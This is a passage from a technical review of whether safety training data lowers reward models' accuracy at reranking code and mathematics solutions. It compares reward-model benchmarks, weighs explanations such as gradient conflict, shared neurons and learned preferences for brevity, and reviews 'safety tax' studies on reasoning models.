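Chance in the selection of test items is less likely to explain the benchmark result than the reranking result. The Reasoning section has 447 mathematics pairs and 984 code pairs, and Lambert and colleagues weight the two subjects equally. If the two reward models disagreed on 20% of the pairs, the difference between their scores would have a standard error of about 1.3 points. The code pairs cover 164 problems in six programming languages, and counting each problem only once raises the standard error to about 2 points. The observed fall of 5.3 points is still more than two and a half times that. Variation between training runs could explain the fall, since each model was trained only once.

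However, a RewardBench difference of this size may be a weak predictor of reranking accuracy. The next table compares the Reasoning scores in Yuan and colleagues' paper with reranking accuracy averaged over the four test sets, with 16 candidates per problem.

| Reward model | RewardBench Reasoning | Average reranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Starling-RM-34B | 90.3 | 37.6 |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 87.0 | 41.4 |
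| Eurus without the Bradley-Terry term for reasoning pairs | 84.2 | 40.8 |
| Eurus without safety pairs | 81.7 | 42.4 |
| Eurus without the extra loss terms | 77.5 | 41.3 |
| Eurus without safety or chat pairs | 73.4 | 39.1 |

Starling has the highest Reasoning score and the lowest reranking accuracy. Because the Reasoning score weights code and mathematics equally, Starling's 90.3 means that it got at least 80% of the mathematics pairs right. Yet it did worse than a random pick when choosing among Mistral's solutions to MATH problems. Removing the extra loss terms from Eurus lowered its Reasoning score by 9.5 points but barely changed its average reranking accuracy. Removing the chat data, however, lowered both measures. Six models are too few to estimate a correlation, but they show that a RewardBench score can change by 5 points without a matching change in reranking accuracy.

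### Why pairs and reranking can disagree

The choice of problems doesn't explain the disagreement. RewardBench's code pairs come from HumanEvalPack, a version of HumanEval in six languages, and its mathematics pairs come from a collection of solutions to MATH problems. Two of the four reranking tests therefore use the same sources.

In each of RewardBench's mathematics pairs, however, a person wrote the correct solution and a language model wrote the wrong one. A reward model can therefore pick the correct solution by recognising the human style, without checking the mathematics. In reranking, one language model writes all the candidates, so that clue is missing. *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2024) criticises RewardBench's mathematics pairs for this difference in form and for testing each correct solution against only one wrong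 solution.

Style could even explain why safety pairs raised the Reasoning score, though no one has tested this. Refusals are often shorter than the harmful answers they are paired with, and human solutions to MATH problems are often shorter than a language model's. If the safety pairs taught Eurus-RM-7B to slightly prefer short answers, it would have scored higher on RewardBench without getting better at finding mistakes.

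Pairwise accuracy and reranking also count errors differently. Pairwise accuracy gives equal weight to every comparison, while reranking depends only on which answer comes first. Suppose two problems each have one correct answer (R) and three wrong ones (W), and a reward model ranks them from best to worst. Retraining changes the order as follows:

| | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Correct answer beats wrong answer | Correct answer ranked first |
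|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | R W W W | W W W R | 3 of 6 pairs | 1 of 2 problems |
| After | W R W W | W R W W | 4 of 6 pairs | 0 of 2 problems |

Pairwise accuracy rises from 50% to 67%, while reranking accuracy falls from 50% to zero.

The gap between pairwise accuracy and reranking accuracy can be wider with 16 candidates. If one is correct and 15 are wrong, a pairwise accuracy of 90% means that an average of 1.5 wrong answers score higher than the correct one. If one or two wrong answers score higher on every problem, reranking always fails. If all 15 score higher on a tenth of the problems and none do on the rest, reranking succeeds 90% of the time. A pairwise accuracy of 90% is therefore compatible with any reranking accuracy from 0% to 90%.

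Real reward models do overrate some wrong answers in this way. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) had reward models choose among up to 32 programs for each problem in MBPP-Plus, a version of MBPP. Many reward models' accuracy eventually fell as the number of programs grew.

### Benchmarks that come closer to reranking

Later benchmarks remove some of these differences. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) uses GPT-4o to write both answers in each code and mathematics pair. It samples several solutions to each problem, keeps one correct and one incorrect, and prepares each in three styles, from concise to detailed with formatting. Within each style, the correct and incorrect mathematics answers have almost the same average length, so length is little help in identifying the correct one.

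RM-Bench scores average over all combinations of styles, including those in which the wrong answer is longer and better formatted. This makes the test much harder, and Eurus-RM-7B did only modestly better than guessing on mathematics and code. RM-Bench's "normal" accuracy, measured on answers in the same style, is the most relevant figure for reranking because candidates from one model usually have similar styles.

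Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) found in *reWordBench* that small changes to the input sometimes pushed the accuracy of leading reward models well below chance.

The correctness section of Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a benchmark by Frick and colleagues, has 2,555 prompts covering code, mathematics, science, general knowledge and instruction following. Each prompt comes with 32 answers from one of four language models. The team left out most prompts for which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the answers were correct. Because the answers come from ordinary sampling, their mistakes are ones that language models make on their own, unlike the bugs in RewardBench's code pairs.

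Even when both answers come from the same writer, style can hint at which is correct. PPE includes a naive baseline that judges answers by their length, and it was right on only 31% of the MBPP-Plus pairs. If it prefers longer answers, choosing the shorter one would be right on about 69%. Only one of the 15 reward models and AI judges in the same comparison did better than that. A developer who reranks programs from the same language model could also use length, so this hint doesn't make the benchmark a worse guide to reranking. A preference for human-written solutions, by contrast, is useless when all the candidates come from a machine.

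Other benchmarks include more than one wrong answer per problem. RewardMATH, by Kim and colleagues, compares a correct solution with several different wrong ones. RewardBench 2, by Malik and colleagues, has no code section. For most prompts it uses one correct answer and three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25%. *AceMath* (2024) measures reranking itself. Its benchmark has 64 solutions to each mathematics problem, from eight language models. It repeatedly draws eight solutions at random and records how often the reward model's top choice is correct. Using several language models brings back some of the style problem, because a reward model can score well by recognising the strongest model's style.

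On that test, the reward model InternLM2-7B-Reward averaged 62.5% and its 20-billion-parameter version 61.3%. On RM-Bench mathematics, they scored 71.4% and 66.8%. The smaller model scored higher on both tests, but its lead was 4.6 points on RM-Bench's pairs and only 1.2 points in reranking.

### How closely benchmark scores track reranking

In the largest comparison, Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose among 16 answers from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model, on seven tests that included GSM8K, MATH and a version of HumanEval. The reward models' average accuracy had a linear correlation of 0.87 with their overall RewardBench 2 scores. Among the benchmark's six sections, Factuality had the highest correlation with average accuracy. Mathematics scores predicted accuracy on the mathematics and coding tests especially well. Correlations were lower for Focus, which tests whether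 answers stay on topic, and Ties, which uses questions with several correct answers.

Liu and colleagues also found that reward models with higher RM-Bench scores were better at selecting answers to HumanEval and MATH problems. They generated the answers with Tulu 2 13B and showed the relationship in a plot, but gave no correlation coefficient in the text. RM-Bench takes its code and mathematics problems from HumanEvalPack and MATH, which may make the relationship look stronger than it would be on new problems.

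A benchmark can correlate strongly with reranking accuracy across very different reward models and still compare similar ones poorly. Malik and colleagues published both benchmark and reranking scores for 17 of their reward models, including three they made deliberately bad by reversing the labels in the training data. Across all 17, the original RewardBench has a correlation of 0.95 with average reranking accuracy. Without the three bad models, the correlation falls to 0.43. For the same 14 models, it is 0.65 for RewardBench 2, 0.81 for RM-Bench and 0.85 for PPE's correctness section. These estimates are imprecise because many of the 14 models are variants of one another, but the benchmarks with the highest correlations are those in which a single language model wrote the competing solutions.

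Two of the 14 models show the problem clearly. They had the same starting model, learning rate and number of passes through the data, but one was trained on the Tulu preference data and the other on the Skywork data.

| Measure | Tulu data | Skywork data |
|---|---|---|
| Reranking, average of seven tests | 53.6 | 49.2 |
| RewardBench | 78.8 | 87.1 |
| RewardBench 2 | 60.0 | 65.6 |
| RM-Bench | 66.9 | 66.1 |
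| PPE correctness | 60.8 | 59.5 |

The Skywork model scored 4.4 points lower at reranking but 8.3 points higher on RewardBench. Part of its lead on RewardBench 2 came from the Safety section, where it scored 91.1 against the other model's 78.7. It scored slightly lower on Mathematics, 61.2 against 62.3. The comparison shows that a change in training data can raise a benchmark total while making the reward model worse at choosing answers, but not that safety data harmed reranking, because the two datasets differ in size and in much besides safety.

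### Results after training are a separate matter

Frick and colleagues compared nine reward models' benchmark scores with how well each one trained an answering model. They had each reward model score 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts and used its preferences to train a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They then collected 12,190 votes from people who compared the trained models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. Reward models with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce models that did worse in the votes. All nine reward models were strong, which makes a positive correlation harder to find, and the votes measured what users liked, not whether code or mathematics was correct.

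Liu and colleagues compared reward models' benchmark scores with performance on mathematics, code and safety tasks after reinforcement learning. The correlation was 0.55 for RM-Bench (p = 0.07) and 0.21 for RewardBench (p = 0.51). Neither is statistically significant, and the study used only four reward models. Kim and colleagues report that RewardMATH scores correlate strongly with the results of optimising against a reward model, while the existing benchmark's scores show almost no correlation.

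A reward model's training results can't be used to judge how well it reranks. The best reranker among Malik and colleagues' 17 reward models was one of the worst for training. It raised the answering model's average score only from 54.1 to 54.5, while the best reward model for training raised it to 60.7. Across the 14 competent models, reranking accuracy and training results had a correlation of −0.54. Malik and colleagues attribute the poor training results largely to reward models that started from a different language model than the answering model, a mismatch that did not prevent good reranking.

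### Weighing the evidence on safety data

The most useful evidence comes from experiments in which reward models trained with and without safety data choose among the same candidates. The Eurus reranking table reports such a comparison, but the differences are too small to rule out chance. Although the rise in the RewardBench Reasoning score is harder to attribute to the selection of test items, it is weak evidence that safety data helps reranking, because the benchmark missed or reversed differences of similar size.

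Accuracy on same-style pairs from a single writer deserves moderate weight as a predictor of reranking accuracy. Peng and colleagues used such pairs from RM-Bench when they changed the labels on refusals, and accuracy on mathematics and code barely changed. A large reranking loss is therefore unlikely in their setting, though a loss of a point or two is still possible.

RewardBench Reasoning results deserve much less weight, whichever view they favour. Liang and colleagues found that safety training left this score almost unchanged, but that is only weak evidence that reranking was unaffected. The small fall on RewardBench mathematics in Su and colleagues' joint training is also only weak evidence about reranking, although their four-test average includes harder benchmarks too. Overall scores that include a safety section can't show whether safety data affects code and mathematics, because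 safety data directly raises the score on that section.

Researchers have little reason to rely on these substitutes, because direct tests take little compute once the reward models exist. The candidates can be generated once and reused for every reward model. Malik and colleagues report that an 8-billion-parameter reward model scores the roughly 7,500 answers in RewardBench 2 in about eight minutes. At that speed, scoring 16 candidates for each of 7,800 problems would take a little over two hours.

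## What could cause a loss

If safety data does lower reranking accuracy, the remedy depends on the cause. Adding mathematics pairs would help if safety data had displaced them, but it would do little about a learned preference for short answers. Any explanation of the Eurus result also has to account for the fact that safety pairs made up only 0.4% of the training data.

### One training step on mixed data

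Two of the explanations, dilution and conflicting updates, come out of a single formula, which Su and colleagues use to explain why joint training falls short. A gradient is a list with one number for each weight in the model, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. Training moves the weights a small distance in the opposite direction. When a batch mixes subjects, the move follows a weighted sum of their gradients. With mathematics and safety in the mix, the mathematics loss changes by approximately

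change = −η × [w_m (g_m · g_m) + w_s (g_m · g_s)],

where η is the step size, g_m and g_s are the two gradients, and w_m and w_s are the subjects' shares of the loss. The dot product g_m · g_s multiplies the matching entries of the two lists and adds up the results. A positive value means that learning safety also helps with mathematics, a negative one that it undoes some of the progress, and zero that the two are unrelated.

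For example, a model with two weights might have a mathematics gradient of (1, 0), a safety gradient of (−0.6, 0.8) and a step size of 0.1. The dot product of the gradients is −0.6.

| Training mixture | Calculation | Fall in mathematics loss |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics alone | 0.1 × 1 | 0.10 |
| Half mathematics, half an unrelated task | 0.1 × 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Half mathematics, half safety | 0.1 × (0.5 − 0.3) | 0.02 |
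| 99.6% mathematics, 0.4% safety | 0.1 × (0.996 − 0.0024) | 0.0994 |

Dilution reduces progress from 0.10 to 0.05, and conflict reduces it further to 0.02. At Eurus's proportion of safety data, progress falls by only 0.64%, with 0.4 points from dilution and 0.24 from conflict. For conflict alone to cancel a tenth of the progress at that proportion, the safety gradient would have to be about 40 times as long as the mathematics gradient.

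A tiny change in a reward model's weights could swap the ranking of two candidates with almost equal scores. But such swaps should help about as often as they hurt, so they would look like chance variation between training runs. Such swaps alone hardly explain a 3.6-point gap on HumanEval.

### Dilution

If dilution is the cause, pairs on any unrelated subject should do as much harm as safety pairs. The harm should also disappear when the reward model is trained on the same number of mathematics examples with or without the safety pairs.

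The Eurus experiment fits neither prediction. Yuan and colleagues added the safety pairs to an unchanged set of reasoning pairs and made one pass through the data, so the reward model saw each reasoning pair once, with or without the safety pairs. The safety pairs only made the run slightly longer. The 340,000 chat pairs should have diluted the reasoning data far more, but they raised accuracy.

Dilution can still occur in runs with a fixed number of steps, because each added subject leaves fewer steps for the others. Even then, the harm may be small for a subject that has plenty of weight. When Su and colleagues weighted the three subjects equally in distillation, code and safety improved, and mathematics barely declined despite losing much of its weight.

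### Conflicting updates

Su and colleagues' evidence for the formula consists of accuracy scores, which could fall for other reasons. Two studies from 2026 measured the gradients directly, but in models that generate answers rather than in reward models, and without safety data.

*Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* compared mathematics and chat gradients while Llama-3.1-8B trained on both by reinforcement learning. The gradients differed in length and often pointed in conflicting directions. The researchers then tried to remove the conflict with "gradient surgery", which subtracts from each gradient the part that points against the other when their dot product is negative. In the two-weight example, surgery changes the safety gradient to (0, 0.8) and the mathematics gradient to (0.64, 0.48). With half the weight on each gradient, a step then lowers each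 loss by 0.032 instead of 0.02.

The researchers applied this separately within each attention or feed-forward block of the network. Average scores on mathematics, chat and instruction following were higher than with ordinary mixed training, by 4.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 4.5 for Qwen-2.5-7B. This is better evidence than the gradient measurements alone, because changing the suspected cause changed the result.

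In *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on code, mathematics, question answering and creative writing, one after another. The model's mathematics score fell from 66.49 after the mathematics stage to 57.66 by the end. But when they trained on all four subjects together, the gradients for mathematics and question answering were almost unrelated across the whole model, though they consistently conflicted in some modules and consistently agreed in others.

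By the formula, conflict in one module and agreement in another cancel out, so a total near zero should mean no harm. But the formula holds only for small steps. Ding and colleagues add a second term for curvature, which describes how sharply the loss bends as the weights move:

change ≈ g · δ + ½ × (length of δ)² × curvature,

where δ is the total movement of the weights during later training and g is the mathematics gradient before it. Once a model has learned mathematics well, g is close to zero and the first term nearly disappears. Moving the weights in a sensitive direction can still raise the loss through the second. If g is zero, a move of length 0.1 raises the loss by 0.005 where the curvature is 1, and by 0.035 where it is 7. The team measured curvature along a selected part of the later changes and found it four to seven times as high as in comparable random directions.

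The damage was also easy to repair. Undoing the later changes in a small, selected part of the network recovered 57% of the mathematics accuracy lost during the question-answering stage. Briefly training the final model on mathematics again brought its score back up to 66.04.

That last result suggests a test for reward models that takes little compute. A researcher could briefly train the two Eurus models, with and without safety pairs, on the same extra reasoning pairs. If the gap closed, that would mean the safety pairs had only moved the weights slightly away from values that work well for reasoning. Curvature damage should be worst when safety training comes last, as a separate stage. Mixing safety and reasoning pairs throughout training lets the reasoning data keep correcting the weights.

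### Shared neurons

*Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, by Tanwar and Atanasova, gives the most detailed look inside reward models trained with and without safety data. They trained 54 reward models from six small language models (three SmolLM2 and three GPT-2), in helpful-only, harmless-only and mixed versions. The mixed models learned from all the helpfulness data plus all the harmlessness data, so the safety data was added without replacing other data, as in the Eurus ablation.

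Tanwar and Atanasova tested the models on 17 sets of helpfulness questions and eight sets of safety questions. Two of the helpfulness sets covered mathematics, and none covered code. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

| Test | Helpful-only | Harmless-only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 17 helpfulness sets | 51.3 | 43.9 | 50.3 |
| All eight safety sets | 30.5 | 70.8 | 60.6 |
| RewardBench 2 mathematics | 39.8 | 35.1 | 40.1 |
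| RewardBench mathematics (Math-PRM) | 71.55 | 47.51 | 78.93 |

Mixing lowered safety scores by about 10 points compared with the harmless-only models, but lowered helpfulness scores by only about 1 point compared with the helpful-only models. It did not lower mathematics scores.

The Math-PRM result is evidence against the claim that safety data harms reasoning. The mixed models beat the helpful-only ones by 7.4 points on average, and beat them for all six starting models. (One appendix table gives the mixed models the same 71.55 average as the helpful-only ones, but the mixed models' individual scores average 78.93.) The result is also weak support for the claim that safety data improves reasoning, because the models probably picked up on the difference in style between the human and machine solutions in these pairs. Among the mixed SmolLM2 models, the smallest, with 135 million parameters,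 scored 94.3%, though a model that small is unlikely to be checking competition mathematics. The largest, with 1.7 billion, scored 54.4%. The harmless-only scores also suggest that the models relied on style, since those based on GPT-2 scored between 64% and 76% and those based on SmolLM2 scored between 19% and 32%, well below chance.

Tanwar and Atanasova took every item that at least one of the two single-purpose models got right and measured the share that the mixed model also got right, which they call "behavioural retention". It averaged 57% on helpfulness and 62% on safety. Retention was above 90% on easy chat comparisons and below 30% on several adversarial tests, where the worse answer is superficially attractive.

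These figures look worse than they are. If the mixed model's successes were independent of the other models' successes, its retention would equal its own accuracy, about 50% on helpfulness. On the adversarial tests, the harmless-only models had done far better than the helpful-only ones, so low retention there means that the mixed models behaved like helpful-only models and lost the advantage of harmlessness training.

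The team then looked for the neurons involved. For each single-purpose model, they selected the 10% of feed-forward neurons with the highest average activity on that model's own kind of data. The helpful and harmless selections overlapped by about 50%, measured as neurons in both sets divided by neurons in either, against 30% for random selections with the same spread across layers. Next came ablation in the sense of switching neurons off, with these effects on the mixed models:

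| Neurons switched off | Change on safety, in points | Change on helpfulness, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | −10.0 | −4.4 |
| Harmless-only | −1.2 | −0.8 |
| Helpful-only | 0.0 | −0.8 |

The shared neurons clearly matter most, although a 50% overlap also makes that group about twice as large as either of the others. A neuron can also matter to two goals without causing conflict between them, since it may serve the same purpose in both.

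To test whether the shared neurons carry conflicting preferences, the researchers copied the neurons' activity from a helpful-only model into the mixed model, then did the same from a harmless-only model. They scored each test +1 if both copies moved accuracy in the same direction, −1 if they moved it in opposite directions, and 0 if neither had any effect. On the safety tests, the average was −0.50, compared with +0.375 for random neurons, so the same neurons carried opposed preferences. On the helpfulness tests, the average was −0.04, which is close to no effect, compared with +0.09 for random neurons.

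The two mathematics tests gave different results. On RewardBench 2 mathematics, the score was +1.00 for both the shared neurons and the random ones, so the two kinds of training did not conflict. On Math-PRM, it was −0.33 for the shared neurons and 0 for the random ones, which is a weak sign of conflict on a test where style probably matters more than mathematics. Tanwar and Atanasova found the clearest conflict over whether to help or refuse, and a similar conflict between refusing and checking a proof is still conjecture. Their models had no dedicated mathematics training to lose, so the experiment needs repeating on a reward model that can distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones.

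### Surface habits

Safety pairs might also teach a reward model to favor short answers, cautious answers and refusals on other prompts, because the better answer in a safety pair is often one of these. The model would then sometimes choose a short wrong program over a longer correct one.

Such habits can spread to prompts that don't call for caution. On an easy set of chat comparisons between GPT-4 Turbo and the much weaker Alpaca 7B, the harmless-only models in Tanwar and Atanasova's study preferred the better answer only 18% of the time. The habit disappeared when helpfulness data was added to the mixture, with the mixed models scoring 88%, slightly above the helpful-only models' 87%. In the Eurus training data, chat pairs outnumbered safety pairs by more than 100 to one, so they would have strongly countered any such habit.

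Safety training doesn't always produce the habit. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 pairs from two safety datasets. Both models scored about 89% on RewardBench's chat section. The difference may come from the data or from the starting models, which could already follow instructions.

Shi and colleagues also examined what the models had learned. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal state into thousands of features, only a few of them active at once. They selected the features whose activity differed most between chosen and rejected answers, then had GPT-4o rate how closely each one related to safety. The top-ranked feature responded to harmful, explicit or discriminatory content. When they reversed the labels on the pairs that depended most on safety-related features and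 retrained the models, safety scores fell sharply while chat scores barely moved, so at least part of what models learn from safety pairs is specific to safety.

Their method deliberately discards features that separate chosen from rejected answers but are unrelated to safety. Those are the features to examine here. If some of them respond to brevity or hedging, a researcher could check whether they are also active on mathematics solutions and whether they affect the scores.

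A simpler test needs only the two Eurus reward models. Both models score a correct solution, the same solution with a cautious sentence added, such as "please check this result before using it", and a shortened version that keeps every step. If the model trained on safety pairs rewards caution or brevity more than the other model does, that preference has carried over from the safety data. Training a third reward model on safety pairs whose chosen and rejected answers match in length could confirm the cause.

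A reward model's preference for some quality lowers reranking accuracy only if wrong candidates have that quality more often than correct ones. The effect could therefore differ between test sets, which might explain why safety pairs seemed to help on MBPP. In Frick and colleagues' benchmark, shorter programs for MBPP-Plus problems were usually the correct ones, so a preference for brevity would have helped there. This explanation is a guess, because those programs came from different models than the Eurus candidates did, and no one has checked the lengths of the Eurus candidates.

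### Different ways of judging

To judge a mathematical solution, a reward model has to follow the reasoning closely enough to find the step that fails. It may judge safety better with a broad review of the user's likely intent, the possible harm and the drawbacks of refusing. A model that learns both approaches might use the broad review on a problem that needs careful checking.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the two styles in *Beyond Length Scaling*, using Mix-GRM, a generative reward model built on Qwen3-8B. For the broad style, they combined several independent assessments into one list of criteria. For the deep style, the judge first solved the problem and then assessed the answers against its own solution, using at most about three criteria. They trained one model on ordinary assessments, one on each style, and one on a mixture. The mixture used broad assessments for matters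 of preference and deep ones for questions with a correct answer. The table shows pairwise accuracy after this first stage of training, averaged over five benchmarks.

| Training style | Preference | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.2 | 72.2 |
| Broad only | 69.3 | 70.2 |
| Deep only | 65.9 | 72.8 |
| Mixed | 70.0 | 73.5 |

Using the wrong style lowered scores by about 2 points in each direction. In one example, two answers named different chemical reactions as the most likely. The broad judge preferred the wrong answer because it discussed every option and included more detail, while the deep judge worked out the reaction first and chose correctly.

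The mixed model, however, beat each specialist at its own task. It also learned when to use each style, matching the type of question 73% of the time after the first stage. A second stage of reinforcement learning, which rewarded only correct verdicts, raised this to 95% and the correctness score to 78.7. About 13% of the model's training pool came from a safety dataset. When Zhang and colleagues used the finished model to choose among ten candidate solutions from Llama-3.1-8B, it still reached 43.2% on MATH, compared with 37.7% for RM-R1.

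The link to safety is an inference, because the preference score covers chat, helpfulness and instruction following but no safety tests. The explanation also applies most naturally to judges that write out their reasoning, and Eurus-RM-7B outputs only a number. If the explanation is right, generative judges should solve mathematics problems before giving a verdict less often after safety training, and instructing them to solve the problems first should restore their accuracy. Anyone with a jointly trained model's written critiques could test the first prediction by counting how often the model solves the problem before judging.

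### Limited capacity

A small reward model may lack the capacity to learn both safety and correctness. If so, the loss from adding safety data should shrink as the model grows, as Bai and colleagues found for helpfulness. As a second check, the next table uses Tanwar and Atanasova's models. It compares each mixed model's accuracy on held-out Anthropic comparisons with the average accuracy of the two single-purpose models, each tested on its own kind of data.

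| Starting model | Single-purpose average | Mixed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2, 135 million parameters | 70.47 | 64.42 | 6.05 |
| SmolLM2, 360 million | 72.52 | 68.54 | 3.98 |
| SmolLM2, 1.7 billion | 74.14 | 73.17 | 0.97 |
| GPT-2 small | 69.73 | 64.89 | 4.84 |
| GPT-2 medium | 71.68 | 68.17 | 3.51 |
| GPT-2 large | 70.59 | 64.67 | 5.92 |

In the SmolLM2 family, the gap shrinks steadily with size, as the explanation predicts. In the GPT-2 family, it shrinks and then grows, although the large mixed model's accuracy varied a lot between seeds.

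All of this concerns conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. On RewardBench 2 mathematics, the largest SmolLM2 model scored 46.07% both with and without harmlessness data, so there was no loss that a larger model could reduce. Limited capacity is also a poor explanation for the Eurus result. The 7-billion-parameter model got better at reranking after training on 340,000 chat pairs, so it should have had room for 3,000 more. Su and colleagues' distilled model, which is about the same size, learned mathematics, code and safety together with little loss.

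### How the explanations compare

Dilution and limited capacity both depend on the amount of safety data, so they are weak explanations for a loss when safety data makes up only 0.4% of the training data. A surface habit is a better candidate, though it has the least direct evidence. A model can learn a simple preference from a few thousand examples, and that preference can raise accuracy on one test set and lower it on another. When safety data makes up about a third of the training data, as in Su and colleagues' joint training, every explanation in the table is possible.

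| Explanation | Prediction | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dilution | Unrelated pairs do equal harm; no harm if the number of mathematics examples stays fixed | Chat pairs helped Eurus; more weight helped code in distillation | Partly tested; does not fit Eurus |
| Conflicting updates | Gradient surgery or a short return to mathematics restores accuracy | Both worked in answering models, without safety data | Tested there; conjecture for safety data in reward models |
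| Shared neurons | Helpful and harmless training push the same neurons in opposite directions | Clear on safety tests; on mathematics, a weak sign on one test and none on the other | Tested for refusals; conjecture for reasoning |
| Surface habits | Brevity or caution raises the scores of solutions | Appeared in harmless-only models on chat; vanished with mixed data | Conjecture for solutions |
| Different ways of judging | The judge solves fewer problems before its verdict | Broad-only judging cost 2 points on correctness; mixing styles cost nothing | Tested for preference; conjecture for safety |
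| Limited capacity | The loss shrinks as the model grows | Held in one model family, not in another | Tested for helpfulness against harmlessness; conjecture for reasoning |

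## Whether safety training costs the answering model its reasoning

Other studies train the answering model itself on safety examples, then measure how many mathematics, science or coding problems it still solves. Researchers call a drop in that number the safety tax. This drop isn't evidence that safety data harms reward models, because either model can get worse without the other. The answering model never changed in the Eurus experiment, so a safety tax can't explain the gap between the two reward models. If safety training does damage an answering model, pass@N falls, and even a perfect reward model has fewer correct solutions to pick from.

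### Estimates from 1 to 31 points

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) introduced the term "safety tax" for reasoning models in *Safety Tax*. They fine-tuned s1.1-32B, a model that writes a long chain of thought before it answers, for five passes on 1,000 harmful requests paired with safe responses, using one of two datasets. In DirectRefusal, every response is a fixed short thought followed by a refusal, while in SafeChain the responses contain long reasoning. The table gives percentages. AIME 2024 and MATH-500 are sets of competition mathematics problems, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions.

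| Version of s1.1-32B | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| After SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |
| After DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |

Average reasoning accuracy fell by 7.09 points after training on SafeChain and by 30.91 points after training on DirectRefusal. DirectRefusal's short refusals left the model less accurate than the ordinary Qwen model it came from, which averaged 40.8 before any reasoning training.

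AIME has only 30 problems, and three of them account for almost half of the 7.09-point loss. The fall on MATH-500 is harder to attribute to the choice of problems. The model got 42 of the 500 wrong before SafeChain training and 63 after it, so at most 105 problems were solved by only one of the two versions. Even at that maximum, McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 0.04. But Huang and colleagues report only one training run for each version.

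A model can lose reasoning ability in safety training without becoming safer. When the team trained another reasoning model, LIMO-32B, on SafeChain, its GPQA score fell by 8 points and its rate of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%.

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) had reported in *SAFECHAIN* that training on their SafeChain dataset preserved performance in mathematics and coding. They took 50,000 prompts from an existing collection and had a 70-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 write five responses to each. They kept about 40,000 prompts for which a safety classifier rated all five responses safe, with one response per prompt. For a comparison dataset, they paired the same prompts with safe replies from GPT-3.5, an older model that doesn't write a long chain of thought. They then trained two smaller R1-distilled models on each dataset. LiveCodeBench is a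 set of programming problems, and the last column gives the share of safe responses to the harmful requests in StrongREJECT.

| Model | Safety data | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | Safe responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-7B | None | 83.4 | 39.3 | 36.4 |
| R1-7B | SafeChain | 83.6 | 39.6 | 53.4 |
| R1-7B | GPT-3.5 replies | 79.4 | 14.5 | 95.2 |
| R1-8B | None | 86.6 | 40.4 | 46.6 |
| R1-8B | SafeChain | 83.2 | 40.5 | 62.3 |
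| R1-8B | GPT-3.5 replies | 70.0 | 17.4 | 98.1 |

Training on SafeChain did not harm coding performance, though R1-8B lost 3.4 points on MATH-500. Training on the GPT-3.5 replies cut both models' LiveCodeBench scores by more than half but made the models much safer.

A later dataset, *STAR-1* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026), nearly matched that safety with a smaller loss of reasoning accuracy. The team gave DeepSeek-R1 a written safety policy and had it reason about 41,000 harmful requests. GPT-4o graded the results, and the team kept 1,000 varied examples with perfect grades. They used these to train five R1-distilled models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Average safety rose by 40 points, while average accuracy on five reasoning tests fell by 1.1 points. The changes in accuracy for individual models ranged from a loss of 3.0 points to a gain of 1.3. A different result on just two AIME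 problems would change one model's average by 1.3 points, so the true loss may be zero.

### Why the estimates differ

The format of the safety examples affects how much coding performance the model loses. When Jiang and colleagues kept the same prompts and changed only the responses, the drop in LiveCodeBench score went from nothing to about 24 points. A reasoning model trained on replies without a chain of thought may learn to reason less on every prompt, including programming problems.

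The amount of data matters less when the responses contain careful reasoning. Wang and colleagues compared training on 1,000 SafeChain examples with training on all 40,000. The 7-billion-parameter model's average reasoning score was 60.4 before training, 60.6 after training on the small set and 59.7 after training on the full one. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's score fell from 44.2 to 41.3 with the small set and to 40.0 with the full one. With forty times as much data, each model scored about one point lower.

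Training on a few hundred short refusals can seriously damage a model's reasoning. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the reasoning accuracy of s1.1-7B fell from 56.6% to 16.4% as the number of DirectRefusal training examples rose from 100 to 600.

The order of training can't explain the differences between these studies, because all of them trained on safety last, with no reasoning data mixed in. But it could explain why there is any loss of reasoning at all. Huang and colleagues call their sequence a simplified version of how DeepSeek trained R1, but R1's final stage trained on reasoning and safety together.

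The training settings may matter as much as the data. Xie and colleagues also trained s1.1-7B on the STAR-1 examples, and its average fell 17 points, from 57.8 to 40.7. In the other study, the same 1,000 examples led to a 1-point drop. Xie and colleagues used a learning rate five times as high, a different starting model and different tests, with a limit of 5,000 tokens for each chain of thought and answer. No one has varied these factors one at a time. Huang and colleagues also used the higher learning rate, so large training steps may explain part of their 7-point loss.

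Scores from different studies are hard to compare because they differ even before safety training. The same R1-distilled 7-billion-parameter model solved 39.0% of HumanEval in Jiang and colleagues' tests and 73.8% in Wang and colleagues'. Jiang and colleagues used a setting that penalises repetition on coding tests, which may have lowered the original model's score. Training on either of their safety datasets raised that score by more than 20 points. Refusals can't have taught the model Python, so the training more likely changed how it laid out or ended its answers.

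### Rewriting the safety data

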